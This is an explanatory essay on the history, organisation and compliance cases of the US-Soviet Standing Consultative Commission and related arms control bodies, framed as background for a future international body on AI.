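# Standing commissions and joint secretariats in arms control, and what they offer a body on AI

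## What these bodies were and which agreements they served

A standing consultative commission is a permanent body in which the parties to an arms control treaty meet to settle questions about how each carries it out. The United States and the Soviet Union created the Standing Consultative Commission (SCC) in December 1972 for the agreements on nuclear missiles and missile defences that came out of their Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). Most of their later treaties also had a commission. Governments have tried other arrangements for similar purposes, including centres that exchange messages, yearly meetings between navies and, for Brazil and Argentina, an agency with a joint staff of inspectors.

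### The treaties and their vocabulary

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) is a land-based missile with a range above 5,500 kilometres. *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, the American Presidency Project's text of the SALT II treaty, equates that figure with the shortest distance between the north-eastern border of the continental United States and the north-western border of the continental Soviet Union. A submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM) serves the same purpose from the sea. A launcher holds a missile and fires it. For most ICBMs of the 1970s, the launcher was an underground silo, and for an SLBM it was a tube in the submarine's hull.

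An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system defends against ballistic missiles with interceptor missiles, their launchers and radars. The *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet* (1972), in the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library's text, defines an ABM radar as one built and deployed for that role, or of a type tested "in an ABM mode".

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the first two agreements on 26 May 1972. The ABM Treaty allowed each country two defended sites with at most 100 interceptors each, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one site. The treaty had no expiry date and lasted until the United States withdrew in June 2002, according to NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear risks. The Interim Agreement, often called SALT I, was a five-year freeze on offensive missile launchers. The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT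 I)* lists 1,054 American and 1,618 Soviet ICBM silos, with ceilings of 710 and 950 submarine launch tubes respectively.

SALT II followed in June 1979 but never entered into force. It would have set a combined ceiling of 2,400 on ICBM launchers, SLBM launchers, heavy bombers and the ballistic missiles that bombers carry, falling to 2,250 in 1981. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* (Podvig and Woolf, 2019) dates the last eliminations to 1991 and the end of the treaty to August 2019, when the United States completed its withdrawal over a Russian cruise missile.

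START I, of 1991, limited warheads as well. The text in the State Department's *START Treaty* gave each party seven years from entry into force to reduce its forces to 1,600 deployed missiles and heavy bombers and 6,000 warheads. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010 and extended in 2021, lowered the limits to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed delivery vehicles, figures reported in VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát vũ khí*. It expired on 5 February 2026. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, pointed out that this left the two countries without a bilateral limit on offensive strategic arms for the first time in decades. Six months later, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) that Moscow had offered to prolong the limits and that Washington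 had declined to hold talks. The New START commission lost its legal basis when the treaty expired, and these "permanent" bodies have lasted only as long as the agreements they serve.

### Counting holes in the ground

The SALT agreements gave neither country the right to send inspectors. Each relied on its national technical means, which NTI's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks Treaty (SALT I)* lists as satellites, aircraft, and electronic and seismic monitoring devices. Each country agreed not to interfere with the other's national technical means or use deliberate concealment to defeat them, although neither had to change its existing construction practices.

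Lowenthal (1982), in *The START Proposal*, an analysis for the US Congress, used "monitoring" to mean collecting data and "verification" to mean assessing the data and deciding what, if anything, to do about them. In Washington, intelligence agencies reported on Soviet activities and policy officials decided whether those activities amounted to a violation, according to Sidney Graybeal, the US commissioner on the SCC from 1973 to 1976. He described this division in a closed hearing, since declassified and published as the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979). Lowenthal also noted that specialists avoided the word "verifiability" because it implied a certainty nobody could reach. They asked whether verification was "adequate" and answered with a level of confidence, from very low to high.

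What the agencies could monitor shaped what the negotiators chose to limit. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on delivery vehicles (missiles and bombers), which would have required extensive inspections on Soviet soil. The Soviet Union refused, purportedly because of the inspections, though Graybeal thought its inferiority in numbers at the time was probably another reason. Around 1966 American planners turned from missiles to launchers. Silos are large construction projects at fixed sites, so analysts can count them in satellite photographs, whereas missiles can be stored out of sight in any building.

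The Interim Agreement did not limit warheads, so both countries could add to their forces by putting several independently aimed warheads on one missile, without digging new silos. Nor could anyone tell from outside a silo how many warheads its missile carried. Lowenthal gave the example of the American Minuteman III, which the United States had tested with up to seven warheads but said it deployed with three. The 550 missiles would count as 1,650 warheads at the declared figure and 3,850 at the tested maximum. SALT II dealt with part of this problem by counting any launcher of a type that a party had developed and tested for multiple-warhead missiles as a launcher of such missiles, whatever was inside.

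### Why signature did not finish the work

American negotiators proposed a standing body in the preliminary talks of November and December 1969, before the treaties were concluded, and the Soviet side agreed. According to a State Department paper that the Senate Foreign Relations Committee printed with the hearing, the reason was that any agreement to limit the two countries' strategic weapons would be complex, so questions about implementation and compliance would need special attention.

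Some of those questions came from the wording. In the Interim Agreement the parties promised not to increase the dimensions of their silos "significantly", which they agreed meant by more than 10 to 15 percent. But it was unclear how the limit applied to a silo's overall size. A silo whose diameter alone grows by 15 percent gains about 32 percent in volume. If its depth also grows by 15 percent, the gain is about 52 percent, enough room for a much bigger missile. Seven years later, SALT II replaced this with a single limit of 32 percent on the growth in internal volume, and let each party choose between width and depth.

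Weapons also changed after negotiations ended. SALT II listed the heavy bombers of 1979 by type and also covered future aircraft that could do the same job in a "similar or superior" manner, with the SCC to work out the criteria. Graybeal told the senators that this task had run into difficulty inside the US government before anyone had raised it with the Soviets. The ABM Treaty had a comparable provision under which the parties would discuss limits in the commission if someone invented a missile defence based on new physical principles.

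The evidence was never complete. Lowenthal observed that an analyst watching a missile factory from above can see raw materials arrive and work shifts change, but cannot identify the product until it leaves the building. Podvig and Woolf write that compliance assessments are almost always a matter of judgment, since a treaty may not clearly cover the activity and the data may stay ambiguous even after careful analysis. A government with doubts about compliance but no proof can keep quiet or make a public accusation, and a commission gives it an option between the two.

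Many multilateral treaties have an independent agency that gathers data and rules on disputes. The US-Soviet treaties had none, and each government drew its own conclusions from its own data. Secrecy is probably part of the reason, since a neutral staff would have needed to see what both sides were hiding. Graybeal described secrecy as a national asset for which the Soviets expected something in return, and he was just as insistent that the United States protect its intelligence sources.

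### Four kinds of body

"Standing body" covers four different kinds of arrangement. In a consultative commission, delegations of the treaty parties meet to discuss compliance questions and agree on detailed procedures. In a message centre arrangement, each government runs an office that sends and receives notifications in a fixed format, for example of a coming missile launch, and the staff pass them on without debating them. In periodic service-to-service consultation, officers of the same armed service from both countries, in practice their navies, meet to review dangerous encounters between their ships and aircraft. The staff of a joint secretariat serve both governments together, unlike those in the other arrangements, and in the Brazilian-Argentine case they include inspectors.

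| Body | Kind | Parties | Year agreed | Staffing | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing Consultative Commission (ABM Treaty, SALT I) | Consultative commission | United States, Soviet Union | 1972 | Two national delegations | Discuss compliance questions, agree procedures; no sanctions |
| Special Verification Commission (INF) | Consultative commission | United States, Soviet Union, then successor states | 1987 | National delegations | Discuss compliance questions, agree on verification measures |
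| Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission (START I) | Consultative commission | United States, Soviet Union, then successor states | 1991 | National delegations | Discuss compliance questions, adjust inspection and other procedures |
| Bilateral Consultative Commission (New START) | Consultative commission | United States, Russia | 2010 | Two national delegations | Discuss compliance questions, adjust procedures |
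| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers | Message centre | United States, Soviet Union, then Russia | 1987 | Each government staffs its own centre | Exchange notifications; no power to judge them |
| Incidents at Sea consultations | Service-to-service consultation | United States, Soviet Union, then Russia | 1972 | Naval delegations from each side | Review incidents and the rules for avoiding them |
| Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials | Joint secretariat | Brazil, Argentina | 1991 | Common staff, with inspectors from both countries | Inspect nuclear facilities in both countries and report to both governments |

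Under its regulations of May 1973, the SCC consisted of "a U.S. component and Soviet component", each of which had its own commissioner and paid its own expenses. The two countries shared a charter, a set of rules and the habit of meeting, but they had no joint office in Geneva where Americans and Soviets worked for a common employer. Each government chose advisers from whatever agencies it wanted, and the president approved the American component's instructions.

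The SCC could therefore produce nothing unless both delegations agreed. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy organisation, notes that the SCC could not impose sanctions. Lowenthal warned members of Congress not to think of it as a court that hears evidence and returns a verdict, since a government that raised an issue there could not be sure of getting the outcome it wanted. NTI goes further, writing that the Interim Agreement had no mechanisms to deal with non-compliance. That is right if a mechanism means a penalty, but the agreement did direct the parties to take their questions to the SCC.

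### Four tests of a verifiable commitment

How much a commission can do with a promise depends heavily on how the parties wrote it. A commitment is verifiable if the other party can tell, from evidence it can actually get, whether it has been kept. Four tests help to recognise such a commitment. It must define the item it covers, so that both parties count the same things. It must require one party to do, or refrain from doing, something the other can detect. It must set a deadline, or at least a date from which the obligation runs. And it must give a party with doubts a way to raise them. These tests apply to promises about data centres as well as to promises about missiles.

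SALT II's rule on surplus weapons passes all four. Article II defined the launchers. Article XI required each party to dismantle or destroy those above the ceiling of 2,400, under procedures that the SCC would settle, and the no-concealment rule was there to help the other side watch. The work was to start on the day the treaty entered into force and to end within four months for ICBM launchers, six for SLBM launchers and three for heavy bombers. Article XVII sent any questions to the SCC. (The treaty never entered into force, so these clocks never started. A well-drafted commitment still needs governments that will ratify it.)

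The ABM Treaty did less well on the third test. It required the parties to dismantle excess systems "within the shortest possible agreed period of time", which set no deadline until they agreed on one, and the SCC had to supply the procedures in 1974. SALT II also contained a promise that fails these tests almost completely. In Article I each party undertook "to exercise restraint in the development of new types of strategic offensive arms", with no particular weapon, act or date attached. A commissioner who complained about a lack of restraint would have had no specific breach to point to. Article IV limits some of the same development in terms that people can check. Apart from one new type of light ICBM, neither party may flight-test or deploy any type of ICBM that it had not flight-tested by 1 May 1979.

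More precise treaty language is not always better. Graybeal told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that clear, mutually agreed definitions were essential, but he also defended some of the vaguest language in the treaties. He argued that if the negotiators had put numbers on what it meant to test a radar "in an ABM mode", the other side could have designed around them. He was also glad that they had not spelled out "deliberate concealment measures", partly because a detailed list would have exposed what American intelligence relied on. Podvig and Woolf similarly find that ambiguous terms open the way to disputes, while excessively rigid ones make a compromise harder to reach. Graybeal's examples suggest that exact definitions suit things one can count, such as silos, and that looser wording is more useful where the worry is evasion, because it leaves a commissioner more room to object.

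## How the Standing Consultative Commission was organised and run

Commissioners who are free to object also need a forum and a procedure for doing so. The United States and the Soviet Union took about three and a half years to establish both, from the American proposal of late 1969 to the regulations of May 1973. During that time, Article XIII of the ABM Treaty set out the commission's tasks, and a memorandum of December 1972 created it.

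### The seven tasks in Article XIII

After the preliminary talks, each side included an article on a standing commission in its early treaty proposals, and the two sides soon agreed on the text, according to an official history that the Senate Foreign Relations Committee printed with its 1979 hearing. The Interim Agreement relied on the same list.

Article XIII has seven lettered items, and in five of them the parties undertake only to "consider" something. Items (a) to (c) concern doubts about compliance. Under (a), the parties consider compliance questions and "related situations which may be considered ambiguous". Graybeal stressed both parts, since the second allowed a government to ask about something puzzling without alleging a breach. Under (b), each party voluntarily provides whatever information it thinks necessary to give the other confidence, but neither can demand it. Item (c)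 covers "unintended" interference with national technical means. The treaty already banned deliberate interference, so a government could presumably complain politely by calling the interference unintended.

Only item (e) requires a result, namely the procedures and dates for dismantling that the treaty had left open. The commission gave these first priority until June 1974.

Items (d), (f) and (g) concern the longer term: changes in the strategic situation, amendments to the treaty and new limits on strategic arms. Robert Buchheim, who followed Graybeal as US commissioner in 1977, pointed out that because the treaty had no end date, the two governments would always have a place to discuss these matters. They made little use of the commission for this purpose. It carried out the treaty's first five-year review in 1977, but talks on new limits stayed with the SALT delegations. Everard's *Standing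 Consultative Commission on Arms Limitation*, which draws on interviews and earlier research, attributes this partly to a Soviet preference for keeping the commission to technical details. Graybeal also wanted the commission kept separate from the SALT delegations, although he thought it could handle amendments if the next round of SALT stalled. He feared that treaty negotiators would "solve" a dispute by writing that the SCC would work it out later.

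### Bargaining over the rules

The SALT delegations formed a joint working group in Geneva in November 1972 to set up the commission that Article XIII called for. Graybeal led the American side and V. V. Smolin the Soviet one. The declassified accounts of their meetings are American memoranda, so they record the Soviet reasoning as the Americans heard it.

The U.S. SALT Delegation's *First Meeting of 'Joint SCC Working Group'* (1972) records that the Soviets brought "Draft Regulations" covering both the commission's charter and its working methods. Graybeal instead wanted a short, publishable charter that left the operating rules to the commission, which could then change them without going back to governments. The Soviet draft also gave each side a chairman and three members, while Graybeal thought two senior officials, probably of ambassadorial rank, would be enough.

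The delegations spent longer on how often to meet. The Americans proposed a minimum number of sessions a year, while the Soviets preferred to meet only when someone had a question. Smolin asked whether the delegations would have to convene merely to learn that neither had anything to raise. He also thought that a special session added to the regular ones would lead the public to assume that something had gone wrong with the agreements. Graybeal replied that an empty agenda was very unlikely and that a regular timetable would reduce the need for special sessions. Smolin's concern about special sessions proved reasonable. When the United States called one in early 1975, several American publications ran articles beforehand speculating about Soviet violations.

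By mid-December the main obstacle was the status of the regulations. The Americans regarded them as an informal draft, while the Soviets insisted they were a package with the charter. On 18 December, according to the U.S. SALT Delegation's *Standing Consultative Commission* (1972), Smolin offered to accept paragraph 8 if the Americans would take the Soviet title, drop the label "Joint Draft Text" and initial the paper. (The American note identifies paragraph 8 only by number, but it was the privacy rule if the numbering did not change before May.) Graybeal had no authority to give up the label. His colleague John Shaw suggested, half in jest, that they sign the charter and keep the regulations as informal guidelines. The same day a Soviet delegate, Oleg Grinevsky, hinted that an American concession on the wording of the closing communiqué would help with "other things". The U.S. SALT Delegation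 (1972) took him to mean the regulations.

Washington had already decided that the charter was worth having even without the regulations. On 14 December, Sonnenfeldt, a member of the National Security Council staff, told Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, that every agency accepted the charter but that the regulations might take time to settle (*SALT Guidance Required Before Recess*, 1972). He added that, given the general international situation, the United States should probably not stonewall.

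The result was the U.S. and Soviet governments' *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America* (1972), dated 21 December. Its six short articles create the commission and give it a third agreement to oversee, the 1971 accord on reducing the risk of accidental nuclear war. Each government appoints a commissioner, a deputy and whatever staff it thinks necessary. The Americans got the minimum they had wanted, set at two sessions a year, and either commissioner could call another "as soon as possible, following reasonable notice". The memorandum also makes Geneva the normal meeting place and lets the commission write and amend its own regulations.

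According to *Standing Consultative Commission (SCC)* (1976), an American government paper, the working group finished those regulations between 21 and 29 May 1973. The commissioners signed them on 30 May, at the first official meeting. Under the protocol of the Standing Consultative Commission (1973), the two commissioners or their successors could amend the regulations, much as Graybeal had wanted, but they had not done so by September 1979.

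### A session in Geneva

The nine regulations of the Standing Consultative Commission fit on a single page, and most deal with how a session is conducted. Under Regulation 3, each commissioner should tell the other in advance, "when possible", what he intends to raise, but he may also bring up any matter within the commission's competence at the meeting itself. Graybeal said that in practice the two sides did give notice.

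The commission held regular sessions in spring and autumn, which lasted between five and eleven weeks according to the dates in the 1976 paper. A 17-day session in January and February 1975 was almost certainly the special session that the United States had called. By September 1979 the commission was holding its sixteenth session.

On the opening day the delegations exchanged notifications of the weapons they had dismantled. Plenary meetings followed, and the commissioners took turns presiding, as regulation 2 required. Smaller, less formal meetings usually included the commissioners, their deputies and their executive secretaries, who also carried messages between the delegations. Regulation 6 allowed working groups, which did much of the drafting. When a compliance question was especially sensitive, Graybeal's Soviet counterpart liked to deal with it almost one to one, with only a deputy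 and an executive secretary present, though the two men still handed over formal statements.

The delegations generally met alternately at the Soviet mission and an annex of the American one. Everard relays a story from Graybeal, who once asked the Soviets to host twice in a row because the usual American room was unavailable. The Soviets immediately became suspicious. The guest normally spoke first, and they wondered whether Graybeal wanted to raise something before they could speak.

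Under regulation 7, the commissioners could record the results of a discussion in writing if they thought it necessary. They made two copies, each in English and Russian, with both languages equally authentic. The press learned little more than when each session opened and closed and when and where each meeting took place. Between sessions, regulation 4 let the commissioners send each other written or oral messages through diplomatic channels.

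Buchheim told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the commission spent the overwhelming share of its time on implementation, such as the procedures for dismantling weapons. The rest was divided about evenly between American and Soviet complaints, because the Soviets insisted on roughly equal numbers. He said that if their own conduct was getting too much attention, they would find something for the Americans to defend.

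### The two delegations

Under regulations 1 and 9, the Commission had two separately funded components, one for each government. Each had a commissioner, a deputy commissioner, an executive secretary and a deputy executive secretary. Regulation 5 let each component choose its own advisers, so a government could change the expertise it brought to meetings without asking the other side.

The president appointed the American commissioner and deputy commissioner. Defence Secretary Laird had wanted the commissioner to come from the State Department and the deputy from the Pentagon (*Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Laird to President Nixon*). Nixon chose Graybeal as commissioner. Graybeal had spent fourteen years at the CIA before joining the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, a separate government agency. The deputies through 1979 were three generals and an admiral. The advisers came from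 several departments and included a senior intelligence officer, who told the commissioner what he could say without exposing American sources.

The Soviets did the reverse, with a general, G. I. Ustinov, as commissioner and a diplomat, Viktor Karpov, as his deputy. Everard reports that the military members carried more weight in the negotiations. The successors of both men, who took over in March 1979, had taken part in the Geneva talks of late 1972. One of them, Viktor Starodubov, had been a colonel in Smolin's working group. Minutes of the Standing Consultative Commission (1974) from June of that year also list two American officers, FitzGerald and DeSimone, who had sat opposite Starodubov at the working group's first meeting. People who had heard the arguments over a rule were therefore often still around when someone had to apply it.

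Neither delegation had much freedom. According to Everard, the Soviet members worked from written directives, reported to an interagency group in Moscow that decided by consensus, and could not discuss anything outside their instructions. He concludes that the Soviets used the commission more to communicate than to negotiate. But Graybeal had the impression that the Soviet members' questions were passed on quickly, and he assumed from his counterpart's hints that sensitive ones went up to Leonid Brezhnev and the Politburo.

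### How Washington decided what to raise

An American compliance question began with intelligence reports. Analysts compared these with the provisions of the agreements, and an interagency steering group on monitoring oversaw the work. If something looked wrong, a second group of policy officials and intelligence officers reviewed the facts and set out the options. This second group belonged to a committee of the National Security Council, which was the Verification Panel before Carter and the Special Coordination Committee (also abbreviated "SCC") under him. According to a State Department history, Carter's committee also handled the SALT II negotiations. Heads of departments could take part if needed, and the president then decided whether to raise the question with the Soviets. Buchheim said bluntly that neither he nor his staff in the commission made that decision.

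The president's instructions also governed what the commissioner said afterwards. The instructions for the April 1974 session, set out in the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 252* (1974), began with an order to keep working towards agreed dismantling procedures. When the Soviets raised a question in Geneva, the delegation sent it to Washington by priority cable the same day.

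Senator Edmund Muskie asked whether officials had criteria for choosing which questions to raise. Buchheim said they applied common sense. A question had to relate to the terms of an existing agreement, and it should not endanger intelligence sources, annoy everyone with trivia or take more surveillance effort than the subject deserved. Beyond that the process was ad hoc, and he thought it probably should be. Graybeal compared it to chess because officials had to think two or three moves ahead. They also had to look at American programmes, in case a complaint could be turned against the United States.

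Senator John Glenn saw a weakness in a system that left the final decision to the president. An administration that had put great effort into selling a treaty to the public would be reluctant to announce early on that the other side was breaking it. Graybeal disagreed, arguing that people who believed in arms control had the strongest reason to raise doubts quickly, since an unanswered doubt would fester and undermine the agreement. The record up to 1979 partly supports both men. The United States raised eight compliance questions with the Soviets over agreements that its own presidents had championed, but by Graybeal's account the first came only in early 1975, almost two years after the commission opened.

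### The back channel

Presidents could bypass these procedures. During SALT I, Kissinger had dealt privately with Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, and with other members of the Soviet government. Graybeal called this the "back channel" and advised the Senate that it should reinforce the commission and never replace it. A private understanding could be reached without the working group or the intelligence officer, and it might leave no agreed text in two languages for later commissioners to rely on. But private talks at a high level could also help resolve a stalled question when both delegations had exhausted their instructions.

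American officials used the same expression for messages that bypassed their own bureaucracy. Gerard Smith, the chief SALT negotiator, sent one such message to Kissinger on 14 December 1972, saying that his Soviet counterpart now had authority to sign the commission's charter and asking him to speed things up in Washington.

### The privacy rule

Regulation 8 requires the commission's proceedings to be "conducted in private" and allows their publication only if both commissioners consent. Buchheim, who called the SCC a "silent service", credited the rule with a substantial part of its success. Privacy let the two sides speak plainly. He said that the word "cheating" came up in the meetings, and that the Soviets would tolerate almost any form of address in private but reacted badly to the same words in public. Graybeal added that privacy let the delegations clear up an ambiguous case before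 outsiders decided that it was a violation and that the agreements were falling apart. Alexei Arbatov, a Soviet specialist, similarly told Everard that treaties this complicated will always produce technical misunderstandings, and that publicity turns them into political quarrels.

The objection is that outsiders had to accept Buchheim and Graybeal's word that the commission worked. Both men had run it, and the case-by-case evidence was in a top-secret paper. Buchheim admitted that the secrecy rule conflicted with the American preference for openness and that he had no complete answer for people it troubled. Muskie also saw a political problem. Newspapers printed detailed charges of Soviet cheating, the government replied that it had resolved everything satisfactorily, and people tend to believe a specific charge over a general denial.

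Buchheim's main reply was that Congress was kept informed, because the executive branch reported any understanding reached in the commission to the foreign affairs, armed services and intelligence committees in each chamber. He also noted that governments customarily negotiate in private, and that the commission was in effect a continuous negotiation. But Glenn's questions revealed a gap in the reporting. The committees received the understandings, and the intelligence committees could also see monitoring reports, but as far as Buchheim knew, none of them saw the minutes of the interagency working group. Officials in that group might consider a suspicion and drop it, so Congress had a much harder time finding out which suspicions the administration had chosen not to raise than checking what the commission had agreed.

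Graybeal's answer surprised the committee's chairman, Frank Church, who had understood from Buchheim that publication needed the consent of both sides. Graybeal confirmed that this was the wording, but said the negotiators of this "very controversial" paragraph had made clear that no commissioner had a veto over a government. He said the US government could publish if it decided that doing so served American interests. He relied on the negotiating record, since the regulation contains no such exception.

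In February 1978 the United States released a public paper on compliance with the SALT I agreements. The Soviets objected the following month and restated the need for privacy, and the Americans explained why they had to keep the public informed. As of July 1979, the Soviets had not formally raised the matter again. But the United States published sparingly. Graybeal told the senators that the detailed dismantling procedures of 1974, which legally bound both countries, were still secret at the Soviets' request.

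## How a suspected violation was raised and settled

The commission met in private, but the State Department issued a public paper in 1978 and updated it in July 1979. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee printed the updated version with its hearing that September. For most complaints, it gives the rule, the evidence, the other side's answer and the outcome. Graybeal also gave the senators his own list of eight questions raised by Washington and five by Moscow.

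The United States raised four of its questions together at the commission's special session in early 1975. They concerned unexplained silos, an air defence radar, a large new missile and the covering of weapons sites.

### A complaint without an accusation

Kissinger passed on President Gerald Ford's instructions for the session in *National Security Decision Memorandum 283* (1975). Graybeal was to tell his Soviet counterpart that the United States was "not accusing or implying" any violation. He would present compliance questions and ambiguous situations, much as Article XIII described them. The aim was to clear them up and, where necessary, get the Soviets to change what they were doing.

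Kissinger expected the session to last about two weeks. Graybeal could carry anything unresolved over to the regular session that opened on 11 March. If the Soviets raised new complaints, Graybeal could ask them to clarify, but he needed further instructions before discussing them.

### Extra silos at the missile fields

The Interim Agreement banned the construction of additional fixed ICBM launchers after 1 July 1972. In 1973 American intelligence found silos of an unfamiliar design being built at Soviet launch sites. *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978), a critical study from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, puts the number at about 150.

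Before the special session, Moscow had told Washington that the silos would house launch control facilities, the protected rooms from which crews fire the missiles. This explanation was plausible, but the sites already had such facilities. The new silos were also big enough for an ICBM, and their doors opened fast enough to launch one.

Graybeal's instructions therefore included a proposal that the Soviets dismantle the old control facilities at each site within six months of finishing a new one, and fit any future silos of this kind with doors that made a launch impossible. These steps would have dealt with the American worry whatever the Soviets intended.

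Ford and his advisers went over the evidence on 5 March, according to the minutes of the National Security Council (1975). Carl Duckett of the CIA said the agency had always believed that the silos were control facilities. William Colby, its director, said that in the worst case the Soviets could gain about 150 launchers if they converted a silo in every group, taking six months to strip it out and install a missile. General George Brown, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought this would be a very expensive way to cheat, since the Soviets were also putting in tunnels, underground buildings and extensive electronics. Defence Secretary James Schlesinger expected the matter to become clear as construction finished. But Senator Henry Jackson, a prominent critic of the SALT agreements, wanted to know how anyone could prove that the Soviets would never convert the silos, and Colby conceded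 that nobody could.

The two sides discussed the silos again in 1975 and 1976. In early 1977 the United States closed the question because its intelligence showed that the Soviets were using the silos for launch control. It kept watching and reserved the right to reopen the question, which was probably the most it could do about Jackson's point. The Heritage Foundation accepted that 150 illegal missiles were implausible, but objected that the State Department had not reported whether the Soviets had dismantled the old control facilities, as the Americans had asked.

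### An air defence radar at a test range

According to the Heritage Foundation, the Soviets had placed the SA-5, an anti-aircraft missile, around some 110 urban areas. If they could upgrade it to shoot down ballistic missiles, they would have the beginnings of the nationwide defence that the ABM Treaty was meant to prevent. Article VI therefore barred both sides from testing air defence equipment "in an ABM mode".

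In April 1972, the American delegation had announced how it would interpret this phrase. It would object, for example, if a radar took measurements of a test warhead during re-entry, or worked alongside an ABM interceptor or ABM radar being tested at the same range. It would not object to radars used for range safety or instrumentation, which track test flights to protect the range and collect data.

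In 1973 and 1974 American intelligence saw signs that an SA-5 radar was tracking ballistic missiles as they came down towards an ABM test range. Colby told the National Security Council that this was the closest thing to a technical violation the United States had found. He added that the activity would be allowed under the American statement if the radar was only used for instrumentation. Schlesinger suggested that the radar operators might be looking at every target that came along, but Colby answered that the pattern was more regular than that. Deputy Defence Secretary William Clements said that the United States could easily have done something similar.

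In the commission, the Soviets denied testing any air defence radar in an ABM mode and noted that the treaty did not limit radars used for range safety or instrumentation. The two American commissioners remembered this defence slightly differently. Graybeal said the Soviets had mentioned the American statement, while Buchheim said they had avoided mentioning it but had made an argument consistent with it. In both accounts, the exemption gave the Soviets an answer, and Graybeal thought it might have hurt the United States.

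The activity stopped soon after the American complaint. The State Department judged that it would have been only a first step towards an upgrade, which would have required much more testing and visible changes to the rest of the system, none of which had appeared. But the Heritage Foundation, citing intelligence sources, counted more than a dozen tests before the complaint and concluded that the Soviets already had the data they wanted. The timing fits either explanation, since the Soviets may have given up a minor activity to protect an agreement they valued, or stopped because they had finished their tests. The case persuaded the two sides to work on a shared definition of such testing, which they later reached.

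### Asking without showing the evidence

Graybeal cited the SA-5 as proof that the commission could discuss a sensitive subject without exposing intelligence sources. The instructions for the special session show how the other complaints could be raised in the same way. On the covering of weapons sites, Kissinger attributed the evidence to "national technical means", a category that both governments accepted, without identifying any satellite or sensor. He described tent-like structures at "a ballistic missile test site" and a large structure over a missile holding area at "an ABM test center", but named neither place. Graybeal was to say that the new missile's volume was "significantly greater" than its predecessor's, without giving a figure.

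The Soviets learned that the Americans had noticed something, but not how clearly they had seen it. Graybeal considered Soviet uncertainty about American monitoring one of the best deterrents to cheating. He warned the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the Soviets must not be able to use the commission to work out American monitoring methods or how well they worked. The United States could show its photographs if a serious threat left no other choice, as it had in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, but by 1979 it had not needed to.

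He knew of no case in which protecting sources had kept the United States from raising a question or defending its position. But he expected trouble over telemetry, the data a missile transmits during a test flight. A commissioner who complains that the other side has hidden a particular channel reveals that his own government listens to it and needs it.

Preparing a case carefully also took time. Graybeal admitted that the United States had delayed raising the SA-5 question for reasons he thought "good and sufficient", which do not appear in the published transcript. He told the senators that a commissioner should have his facts straight before he speaks, because kicking the Russians with "a soft toe" might hurt the kicker. But if the Heritage count is right, the Soviets were still running tests while Washington prepared its case.

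### Old launchers that came down late

The Soviets were the first to raise the one case that Graybeal called a clear violation. Under the Interim Agreement, they could put more than 740 submarine launchers into service, up to a ceiling of 950, only if they retired an older launcher for each additional one. The 1974 dismantling procedures required them to start dismantling the old launcher when the new submarine left port for sea trials and to finish within four months.

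By early 1976 the Soviets had 51 launchers to dismantle. American officials saw that the work would be late and decided to raise the issue, but before they did, the Soviets acknowledged in the commission that they had not finished dismantling 41 of them. The Soviets gave technical reasons and promised to finish by 1 June. They also accepted an American demand that no more submarines with replacement launchers begin sea trials until then. The State Department reported that the Soviets met both conditions.

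Howard Stoertz, an American intelligence officer at the hearing, thought such an admission must have been difficult and would have needed approval from the highest leadership. The Soviets also had practical reasons to be candid. They had to report on dismantling at the start of every session, and the Americans could compare each report with satellite photographs of the sites. Earlier, American analysts had expected the Soviets to report six submarine launchers above the 740 mark. The Soviets reported 23, and the analysts then confirmed the Soviet figure.

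The columnist Jack Anderson gave a different account in the *Washington Post* four days before the hearing. Citing intelligence documents, he wrote that the Soviets had lied in June 1976 and had not finished dismantling the launchers until October. At the hearing, Church read the column aloud, and Raymond McCrory of the CIA corrected its account of 1975, when the Soviets had already started dismantling 34 old launchers by the time they passed 740. On the October date, the published transcript has only Graybeal's remark that the Soviets "did eventually get back on schedule", followed by a deletion.

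The senators also wanted to know what kind of breach this was. McCrory said there was no evidence that the Soviets had ever had more working launchers than the Interim Agreement allowed, and that the procedures set the deadline. Muskie replied that the procedures spelled out what the agreement required, so missing the deadline was at least a technical breach of it. McCrory left that to the lawyers, but Graybeal said the procedures were as binding as any other international agreement, so on his account the Soviets had broken a legal commitment even without exceeding the launcher limit.

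### A missile that nobody had defined

The American complaint about the SS-19, a new Soviet ICBM, had a much weaker legal basis. Article II of the Interim Agreement barred both sides from converting launchers for light ICBMs into launchers for heavy ones, but the parties never agreed on what made a missile heavy. On the last day of the talks, the American delegation announced that it would treat as heavy any ICBM "significantly greater" in volume than the largest light one then in service. The Soviets made clear that they disagreed. They then replaced the SS-11, their existing light missile, with the SS-19. The Heritage Foundation puts the volume of the SS-11 at 69 cubic metres and that of the SS-19 at about 100, some 45 percent more.

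The limit on silo dimensions did not prevent this, because the Soviets made better use of the space they had and deepened some silos by the permitted 15 percent. Graybeal said that the limit was meant to keep the much larger SS-9 out of SS-11 silos, and that no one should have "dreamed" it would also deal with the SS-19.

The Soviets first tested the missile in April 1973, nearly two years before the United States raised it in the commission. McCrory explained that analysts had needed time to measure its volume. Graybeal added that officials had disagreed about how to approach the problem.

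Ford's advisers privately did not think the Soviets had broken the agreement. Kissinger told the National Security Council that "what they are doing is legal", and that the MX, a planned American missile, would be in the same class. Schlesinger said that unilateral statements "make you feel good, but not much else". He found it ironic that the United States would violate its own unilateral statement if it built such a missile, while the Soviets could not violate the statement because they had never accepted it.

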